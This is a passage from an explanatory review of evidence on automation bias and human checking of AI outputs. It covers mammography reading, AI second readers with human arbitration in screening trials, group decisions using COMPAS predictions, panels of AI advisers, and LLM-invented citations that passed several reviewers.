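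The other trial, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (2023), had a similar outcome. Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of an AI's measurements of heart function and 27.2% of those by sonographers, the staff who perform the scans. The final measurements were slightly closer to an earlier cardiologist's independent assessment when the AI had made the first measurement. A good AI can be a better first reader than a person, even if the second reader changes less of its work. The number of changes shows how carefully someone is checking only if the number of errors is also known.

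### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

The Strasbourg readers seem sceptical of the AI, but older studies found strong deference to software. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied an earlier type of program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. They chose 60 cases, 30 with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers the program had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the program's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

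| Cancers | Recalled with the program's marks | Recalled without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Of the remaining unmarked cancers, readers recalled 33% with the program and 54% without it.

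The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The readers who used the program also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That gap was not statistically significant, but it may mean these readers were more reluctant to recall anyone. If so, the program's effect on unmarked cancers was closer to 16 percentage points than 25.

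The readers had used the program in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. This time it missed two-thirds, and nobody had warned them. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched less carefully when there were no marks, while others noticed something doubtful but were reassured by the lack of a mark. The readers had been told to examine the films before looking at the program's output, but this evidently gave limited protection.

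In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured what happens when the machine gives a wrong rating. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

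| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice and don't show how the radiologists would have done without any, but the drop is still very large. One likely reason for the contrast with Strasbourg is the readers' experience with the AI. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions in a row, while the Strasbourg readers worked with an AI that wrongly flagged more than a quarter of healthy breasts. Conte and Jacobs found the same pattern among people checking transcripts, who relaxed only after a highly reliable first checker. An AI that raises fewer false alarms might therefore receive less scrutiny when it is wrong.

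More recent experiments suggest that the type of AI error also matters. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But for the 14 healthy women the AI wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

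A false alarm from the AI made readers less likely to raise one themselves, probably because of the scores it displayed. The AI marked anything that scored at least 10 out of 100 and showed the score with each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers flagged her without the AI, but only two did with it. The readers may have taken the low score as evidence that she was healthy. If so, they were deferring to the AI on its false alarms as well as on its misses.

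However, both changes amount to fewer recalls, and every reader did the round without AI first, so the readers might have become more cautious about recalling women for some reason other than the AI. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would have tested this.

When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes paused on 0.44 places per second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with a fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity, so some readers probably saw the tumour and dismissed it, although an average for the whole image can't show where they looked.

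False marks can also mislead readers, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans for bulging arteries. When an AI wrongly marked a scan, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The very experienced readers' share stayed at 63.3%. Each level of experience had only three readers, so the contrast may partly reflect differences between individual readers.

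A team led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan found that asking radiologists to decide before they saw an AI's answer made little difference to automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the team secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The six radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after making their own assessment, they still changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases.

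Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI cut both rates to about 17–18%. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement. *AI bias may impair accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports Dratsch's suggestions to show the probability of each output and make users feel accountable for their decisions. The case of the healthy woman in the NHS readers' test shows a risk in displaying such numbers, because a low score on a real tumour could falsely reassure the reader.

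### Errors that the AI and the readers share

Human readers who have never seen an AI's output still make some of the same errors, so their readings don't correct them. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, using 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. Three retina specialists had assessed every photograph without seeing the AI's verdict or each other's. The researchers combined the stored verdicts as if the AI and one specialist had read each photograph and another specialist had settled any disagreement. This is equivalent to a majority vote, in which both specialists must contradict the AI to correct it.

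The ranges below cover the three possible pairs of specialists:

| Disease | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 230–338 of 358 | 2–20 of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 65–70 of 72 | 17–20 of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 490–492 of 492 | 0–1 of 2 |

The specialists corrected most of the false alarms but far fewer of the misses. Their misses overlapped with the AI's most clearly for macular degeneration. The reported agreement between two of the specialists implies that both of them flagged about 82% of all the photographs with the disease. If their misses had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have corrected about 55 of its 67 misses, but no pair of specialists corrected more than 20. Deference can't explain this, so the AI and the specialists must have found the same photographs hard, which is what the variance term in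 Eckhardt and Lee's formula represents.

The real overlap is probably larger, because the specialists' own verdicts helped determine which photographs counted as diseased. If all three agreed that an eye was healthy, the study counted it as healthy, so a case that they and the AI all missed would not appear among the 67.

For macular degeneration, two of the three combinations with an AI still found more cases than the specialists alone (91.6% and 95.0%, compared with 84.5%), but with more false alarms. Two of the four authors work for VUNO, which makes the AI. The simulation also leaves out anything that might change when real readers know an AI is involved.

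For real use, Baek and colleagues recommend that each reader record and confirm a verdict before seeing the AI's, which should be shown only in cases of disagreement. This is stricter than asking readers to look first, because they can't revise their answer afterwards. Readers would still catch the errors they can spot unaided, but even the best pair of specialists would have left uncorrected 47 of the 67 cases of macular degeneration that the AI missed.

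## An AI as second reader, with humans arbitrating

A screening programme can also use an AI as the second reader. The AI and the human each assess the mammogram without seeing the other's assessment, and people arbitrate when the two disagree. Neither reader can defer to the other, so this arrangement should preserve whatever the AI detects and humans miss, which could be a lot. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a Dutch study in which an AI missed some cancers that radiologists had recalled, but found about as many that the radiologists had missed. The benefit to patients depends on how the arbiters handle the AI's flags.

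### The London study

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on the records of 50,000 women from two London centres in the NHS programme. A Google AI read the old mammograms. The researchers left out 4,354 women whose images the AI could not handle, such as those with breast implants, and 44 with inadequate records. For each of the remaining 45,602, they compared the two humans who originally read her mammogram with a pair made up of the first of those humans and the AI.

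Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases afresh. One centre required arbitration only when the two readers disagreed, and the other required it whenever either reader flagged a woman. The arbiters looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one before they saw the two readers' opinions. The AI's opinion consisted of boxes around suspicious areas, with no score or explanation. Only one arbiter had used AI before, but all had watched a ten-minute video about this system and studied 100 practice cases with the correct answers.

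The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months and counted 723 cancers. The programme had found 352 of them at the original screen. Another 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were found at the next screening round, three years later. The last two groups show whether the AI could have led to an earlier diagnosis.

| | Two humans: before arbitration | Two humans: after | Human and AI: before arbitration | Human and AI: after |
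|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The historical readers score 100% in the top row by definition, because a cancer counts as found at the original screen only if their flags led to a diagnosis. The AI could at best equal them there.

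The AI's advantage is in the next two rows, and arbitration removed most of it. The percentages correspond to 124 later cancers flagged by the human and the AI, against 51 flagged by the two humans. After arbitration, 31 and 21 remained, so the AI's lead shrank from 73 cancers to 10. Overall sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher with the AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study met its main goal of showing that replacing the second human made results no more than five percentage points worse, but it found no convincing evidence of earlier detection.

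Arbitration was still necessary because, without it, the human and the AI would have recalled nearly 12% of healthy women instead of about 3%.

The lead of 73 cancers also overstates how well the AI detected cancer. On its own, the AI flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers, but it marked the right place in only 16% and 15%. In the other flagged cases, it picked out a woman who had cancer, or soon would, because of something else in the image. Even a correctly placed flag might not have led to a diagnosis, since further tests can miss a tumour that is still very small.

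### Why arbiters overruled correct flags

The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, 80 of whom had interval or next-round cancers. Expert readers had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of the 93:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The wrong place | 36 |
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places | 20 |
| One of several cancers | 4 |

The arbiters are hard to blame for the 36 women in the top row, because the box they were looking at had no cancer in it. The other 48 women are the more serious loss, and if the arbiters had recalled all of them, final sensitivity would have been about 56% instead of 49%.

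But the arbiters would have had to pick these women out from the 2,307 healthy women on whom they also overruled the AI. About 96% of their dismissals were correct. Recalling everyone they dismissed would have meant 25 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with about 6.5 for the human second readers in the Dutch programme. It would also have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%.

The arbiters could consult earlier mammograms when these were available, but the AI did not use them. Of the women with cancer for whom arbiters overruled the AI, three-quarters had an earlier mammogram, compared with half of all the cases that arbiters saw in the AI arm. Readers generally find it reassuring if a spot has not changed since the last screen, and Warren and colleagues suggest that this may have led the arbiters to dismiss some cancers.

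Shared blind spots probably played a part too. When the AI alone flags a cancer, one trained human has already looked at the image and cleared it. The arbiters come from the same profession, so they are likely to find the same cancer hard to see. Eckhardt and Lee's variance term therefore applies at arbitration too. This shared difficulty could help explain why arbiters kept 41% of the later cancers flagged by two humans but only 25% of those flagged by a human and the AI.

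Distrust is another possible explanation. Fifteen of the 21 arbiters who answered a survey said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcium deposits. The study can't show how much distrust contributed, because no arbiter was shown the AI's boxes as if a colleague had drawn them.

### Less reading, more arbitration

Replacing the second reader with the AI halved the number of human readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. If the women whose images the AI could not handle still had two human readers, the reduction would be 46%. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every flag.

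Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would save 40% of reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under that assumption, however, their counts of readings and arbitrations give a saving of about 34%, or 31% if the excluded women are included. That is still a large saving for a service short of radiologists, but it requires more arbitration, which is the work people find hardest.

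Google built the AI, employs some of the study's authors and trained the arbiters. It also set the AI's threshold using 10,000 earlier cases from each centre, as it would for a real customer. A British public research funder paid for the study, and commercial bias does not seem to explain the disappointing result on earlier detection.

A more important limitation is that the arbiters' decisions, like those of the Dutch arbiters, affected nobody. In both arms the arbiters released about 26 of the 352 cancers that the original process had caught, though some loss is inevitable when different people rejudge borderline cases.

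### Who saw what in live programmes

British screening had tried software in place of a second reader long before this. CADET II, a trial published in 2008, compared two human readers with one reader who used an older detection program. The single reader found nearly as many cancers but recalled more women. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma et al., 2023) also describes a rise in recalls when the British programme tested such software. In CADET II, the person who saw the program's marks also made the decision, so the software aided one reader rather than serving as an independent second one.

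Three large European studies have since used modern AI on women who were actually attending screening. They differ in when people saw the AI's output:

| | What the AI did | What radiologists saw before their first verdict | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD (Stockholm) | Read every mammogram alongside two radiologists | Nothing from the AI | Any flag led to a consensus discussion, where radiologists could see the AI's findings |
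| MASAI (southwest Sweden) | Scored the risk and decided whether one or two radiologists would read | The AI's risk score | Readers turned on the AI's marks at the end of their reading, then decided or referred the case to two colleagues |
| PRAIM (Germany) | Tagged clear cases as normal and raised an alert about highly suspicious ones | The "normal" tag, if there was one | A radiologist who cleared a highly suspicious case got an alert and could change the verdict. Any remaining flag led to a consensus conference |

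ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to the London arrangement. It kept both radiologists, so its researchers could calculate what any combination of readers would have flagged. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study as finding that one radiologist and the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

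A later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, followed the flags through the consensus discussion. It covered 54,991 women:

| Flagged by | Women | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
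| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancers being found. The panel seems to have required much stronger evidence to act on an AI flag. But the AI's flags might have been either obvious cancers or obvious mistakes, in which case the panel chose well. Counting how many of the 1,800 women it did not recall later developed cancer would test this. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers planned to do so once enough time had passed.

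The panel also gave little weight to the absence of an AI flag. The AI had not flagged 623 of the recalled women, nearly half the total, and only 18 of those 623 had cancer. A panel that gave more weight to the missing flag could have spared many healthy women further tests, but it might also have missed some of the 18 cancers. Experiments show that this risk is real, because readers in them relied too much on the absence of a flag.

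In both London and Stockholm, the AI's reading was independent and contained useful information, but much of that information did not affect the outcome. An independent reading helps only if the people who make the final decision can tell which of its flags to act on.

How often arbitration panels act on the AI's flags varies a good deal. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI alongside two radiologists at a German screening unit with 15,356 participants. Its flags sent 861 more women to the consensus conference, and the panel recalled 149 of them (17%), compared with 4.6% in Stockholm. Ten had cancer, which raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115. The German unit recalled more women in general, so its panel may have been more willing to recall anyone. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, all of a type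 that tends to grow slowly, while the AI missed four of the unit's 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. A panel that learned to trust the AI fully would therefore become more likely to miss aggressive cancers.

### Showing the AI's output earlier

MASAI took nearly the opposite approach to blinding. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, explain that they wanted to create a "beneficial bias", so that radiologists would search harder when they knew a case was high-risk and raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The researchers told readers to recall the riskiest 1% or so unless the AI's finding was obviously false, but readers recalled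 only 38.9% of those women.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to two radiologists without AI. The AI group had 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765). The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*:

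| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This trial is the strongest evidence that a programme can replace much of its second reading with AI, because it was randomised and counted the cancers that screening missed. The fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with between 35% fewer and 18% more.

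The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted with care. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Women were randomly assigned to two groups of almost equal size, so the groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers, yet the AI group's total was about 65 higher. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round without AI, and finding them earlier would be a benefit. Others might never have caused harm, and chance may account for some of the gap. Results from the next round would help to separate these explanations.

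MASAI can't show that independence is unnecessary either. It tested risk scores, marks, instructions and a different allocation of readers together, so nobody knows which of them produced the results. Its success does show that an AI's information can affect the final decision if radiologists have it while they are reading the case.

PRAIM combined the two approaches. Its radiologists could see in advance which cases the AI had tagged as normal, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on cases without a tag or an alert. For the most suspicious cases, the AI showed nothing until the radiologist had reached a verdict. If the verdict was "normal", an alert then showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

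Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077. Consensus conferences then recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer. About 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1% of the AI-only flags in Stockholm. One reason is that the German AI alerted only on the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, while the Stockholm AI flagged about 5.5%. People have more reason to take an alert seriously when they get few alerts and many of them are right.

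The paper's statement that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed is too strong. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and for 59% of the women in the AI group only one of them used the AI, so the other might have flagged the cancer anyway. No one yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

PRAIM was also not randomised. Its 119 radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI software, and some used it for the cases tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest. After adjusting for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with slightly fewer recalls in the AI group. More than half of the extra cancers were confined to the milk ducts, and some of these would never have become dangerous. The study has not yet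 reported interval cancers. Some authors work for Vara, which makes the AI.

### Making flags easier to use

Warren and colleagues propose several changes that would give arbiters better information. The AI could indicate whether each box contains a mass or calcium deposits and how confident it is, although the NHS readers' test suggests that people may take a low score as reassurance. It could also compare the mammogram with earlier ones, so that an arbiter who sees no change would know that the AI's result already took that into account. A higher threshold would mean fewer false boxes. The AI drew an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes on the overruled cancers, compared with 0.52 on all cancers.

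Another proposal is to skip arbitration when the AI is very confident about a flag and send the woman straight to further tests. This would stop arbiters from dismissing the AI's best findings, but it would remove the human check on its most confident mistakes. It would probably catch few of the cancers that are otherwise diagnosed later, because most of those are subtle and the AI may not be very confident about them.

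Feedback may be more useful. An arbiter who wrongly dismisses a flag usually learns of the mistake years later, if at all, while one who wrongly accepts a flag finds out within weeks. Arbiters therefore see far more evidence of the AI's false alarms than of their own misses. Warren and colleagues suggest showing them how the AI's past flags turned out, including those they overruled.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a much larger trial now under way, in which 30 British screening sites will study AI as a replacement for the second reader among 700,000 women. If the sites record every flag that arbiters dismiss and follow those women until the next screening round, the trial could show how many cancers arbiters wrongly dismiss in actual screening.

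## Groups that discuss an algorithm's advice

The London arbiters worked in pairs and could discuss a case, as people often do when they review documents and plans in meetings. The Berlin experiments provide little evidence about such discussions because their pairs were not allowed to talk.

### Predicting reoffending alone or in a group

Chiang, Lu and colleagues seem to have made the first direct comparison of groups and individuals, in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023). They recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight facts, such as the defendant's age, charge and earlier offences. Everyone also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial tool that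 American courts have used.

The researchers registered their plan in advance. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in groups of three, which had to agree on an answer in a chat room. Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned what had happened in each case, so they could see that the tool was right about only five. They then judged six more, with a bonus of 40 cents for each correct answer. Some people dropped out, which left 49 groups of three and 43 of two to compare with 93 individuals.

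| | One person | Group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% | 0.1 |
| Followed the tool | 60% | 73% | 0.5 |
| Followed the tool when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% | 0.4 |
| Rejected the tool when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% | 0.4 |
| Confidence when rightly overturning the tool, from 1 to 5 | 3.81 | 4.09 | 0.3 |

(The effect sizes are the differences divided by the standard deviation, calculated from the reported statistics. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.)

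Every difference except the one in accuracy was statistically significant. The margin of error on accuracy is about 6.5 percentage points, so groups could have been anywhere from four points worse than individuals to nine points better.

Groups followed the tool more than individuals did, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With a tool that was right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would have made groups about ten percentage points more accurate than individuals. But groups would still have been worse at catching the tool's errors, which is what matters if they meet to check it. Individuals rejected 47% of the wrong predictions, while groups rejected only 32%.

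Assignment was not fully random. The researchers moved 22 people into the solo condition because they could not find them a group, and they removed inactive members from groups. These changes probably don't explain the results, since people in the two conditions had performed alike during practice.

The finding on confidence is weaker. Its *p* value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold, and ratings of the same decision by members of one group are not independent. Groups also overturned fewer wrong predictions, so the ones they did overturn may have been the cases where someone felt sure.

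### How the tool settled arguments

The chat logs suggest why groups followed the tool more. The chat room opened with a message giving the tool's prediction, and many groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with it. An early figure like this can anchor later judgements. Some members cited the tool to support their own view or reminded the others what it had predicted. When a group couldn't agree, it sometimes used the tool as a tiebreaker. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

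In another group, a member thought the case could go either way and noted that the tool predicted reoffending. A second member objected that it was only the defendant's second offence and that the first had been as a juvenile, and the others came to agree. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept the tool's answer when their members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when someone strongly disagrees. That would also explain the higher confidence. However, individuals also saw the prediction first, so anchoring explains the difference only if discussion strengthens the anchoring.

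The way pairs break ties could by itself explain the increase. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of following the tool on every case, the rate observed for individuals. A majority of three would follow it 65% of the time, and two people would disagree on 48% of cases. If disagreeing pairs always sided with the tool, the experiment's mix of pairs and trios would follow it 74% of the time, close to the observed 73%. If they chose at random instead, the overall rate would be 63%.

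The results for groups with more varied thinking styles suggest the opposite. The researchers had measured how far each person's unaided predictions depended on the defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. They classed 13 groups as highly diverse because even their two most similar members leaned in different directions. These groups followed the tool in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, although they should disagree more and need a tiebreaker more often. Open disagreement may have led them to discuss the case properly. But they were no more accurate, and 13 groups are too few for a firm conclusion. A pair could also meet this definition much more easily than a trio, so group size may have affected the comparison.

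### A task with little to check

Participants had no good way to tell when the tool was wrong. They had only the eight facts that everyone had already seen, whereas Skitka's students could check gauges that were always right. In a pilot study, people without the tool predicted correctly 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Following a wrong prediction was often not a commission error in the usual sense, because nothing available clearly contradicted it. The experiment shows how groups weigh advice they can't verify, and reviewers who can open the source documents may behave differently.

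The participants were also anonymous strangers without legal training who met once, had little at stake and communicated only by text. Professionals may not defer in the same way, since the London arbiters overruled many of the AI's correct flags. COMPAS is an old tool, tested here on defendants from 2013 and 2014, and it gave a yes or no without reasons. A language model usually gives reasons, which may make a wrong answer more persuasive but also give a group something to check.

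### Second opinions without a discussion

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions without discussion. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw the verdict of another worker who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions made participants less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Even opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI most often, on 77% of reviews, cut over-reliance by 12 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6. Opinions from workers who disagreed with the AI more often had larger effects in both directions and made participants take longer. Accuracy did not improve, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If over-reliance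 fell by 12 points and under-reliance rose by 6, second opinions would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

One reason for this drawback is that the second opinions were not very accurate. Based on the reported agreement rates, even the workers who agreed most with the AI judged only 72% of the reviews correctly. They corrected 40% of its errors but contradicted 18% of its correct answers.

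Many participants can't have read the reviews properly. Half finished within 176 seconds, although the reviews contained at least 5,600 words. Reading them all in that time would require about 1,900 words a minute, several times normal speed. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used disagreement as a rough sign that the AI was unreliable, instead of working out who was right. People skimming this fast could hardly have worked that out, so careful reviewers might get more from a second opinion.

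In a second experiment, labelling the same opinions as coming from a person or another AI made no detectable difference. The label may matter in other tasks. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found that students relied more on ChatGPT than on fellow students when estimating how much of a fake news article a human had written.

In the third experiment, people saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Having the option still raised under-reliance. But the 31 people who asked at least once and received opinions from the workers who agreed most with the AI followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the option. Their under-reliance did not rise significantly, and their accuracy (73% against 69%) was not significantly different.

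This is the most promising result in the paper, but it comes from a small group who chose to ask for an opinion. They asked for one on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right, so they could barely tell when they needed one. The analysis also seems to have counted each judgement separately, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

Group discussion made people follow the algorithm's advice more, while second opinions made them follow it less. This may be because Chiang's group members had all seen the tool's answer, whereas Lu's second advisers had not seen the AI's answer. The tasks also differed, and only the groups had to agree. Neither arrangement clearly made people better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on how an AI's advice is displayed. With a richer display,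 people followed correct advice more often (77.4% instead of 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%).

### Panels of AI advisers

A reviewer can now put the same question to several AI models, creating a group with only one human member. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave another 88 people advice from three AIs with human names and faces. Each person predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want a second date. Participants answered before seeing any advice and could then change their answer.

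Three advisers led to more correct answers than one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (68% against 64%), but there was no detectable improvement on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The human names and faces made no difference to accuracy.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect. The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from that of most of a three-AI panel:

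| Task | Kept a right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept it when one AI dissented | Switched to the right answer of a unanimous panel | Switched when one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When one AI disagreed with the others, people were much more willing to stand by a right answer, but also less willing to give up a wrong one. Switching was often reasonable when the AIs all agreed, because they tended to be more accurate then. But the AIs were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases, with explanations written by a language model, so they could easily share errors.

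### Language models that guide the discussion

A language model can be told to argue against a group that settles too quickly. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), 120 groups predicted reoffending with a risk tool, and most also had a language model that opposed either the tool or the group's majority. The model either raised objections only at the start or replied throughout. Only the version that opposed the tool throughout improved accuracy, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Because the experiment tested four versions and the *p* value was 0.047, the improvement could easily be due to chance. The experiment also found no sign that any version made groups follow fewer of the tool's wrong predictions.

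A devil's advocate may still help people who are reluctant to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), some junior members felt that the devil's advocate had given minority opinions more weight, though senior members found it less useful over time.

The clearest success comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the three sets of information pointed to different candidates. Groups could identify the best candidate only by sharing what they knew.

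Of the groups without help, 32.6% chose the right candidate, compared with 56.5% of groups with a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement. Having the model write to each member privately rather than to the whole group made no difference to accuracy. Part of the gain may come from agreement itself, because a group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously.

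The model didn't have the right answer and recommended nobody, so the experiment doesn't test automation bias. It does show that when members have private information to share, a meeting can achieve something that one careful reader can't. The groups using COMPAS had no such information, so discussion could add only another interpretation of the same eight facts.

### Wrong advice from a language model

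No known experiment compares how groups and individuals respond to wrong advice from a language model. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study in which such advice misled people. Valerio Capraro and two colleagues chose questions that AI models usually get wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in a film. With AI advice, the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share of people willing to say they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. A group might do better if one member remembered the film, or its members might defer to the AI when they disagree.

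*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 96 students on how they had used language models in three individual and three team assignments. The share of responses reporting no verification of the output rose from 7.4% for individual work to 32.6% for teamwork. But the share reporting no use of a language model rose almost as much, from 12.9% to 33.7%, and students who hadn't used one had nothing to verify. One of the team assignments also involved no coding, so there was no code to test. Finding out whether teamwork made students less careful would require comparing only students who had used a model, on similar assignments.

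## Language-model errors that passed several reviewers

Courts and governments sometimes publish records of who handled a faulty document and what each person checked. Two such records from 2025 concern documents that cited sources invented by a language model. In both cases, several professionals handled the document, but an outsider found the errors.

Like airline accident reports, these records show how a review can fail but not how often, because errors caught in time are rarely made public. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, searched 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people relied on AI without adequate checking. They found more such cases as AI spread, but their count also leaves out most errors that were caught in time.

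### Lacey v. State Farm

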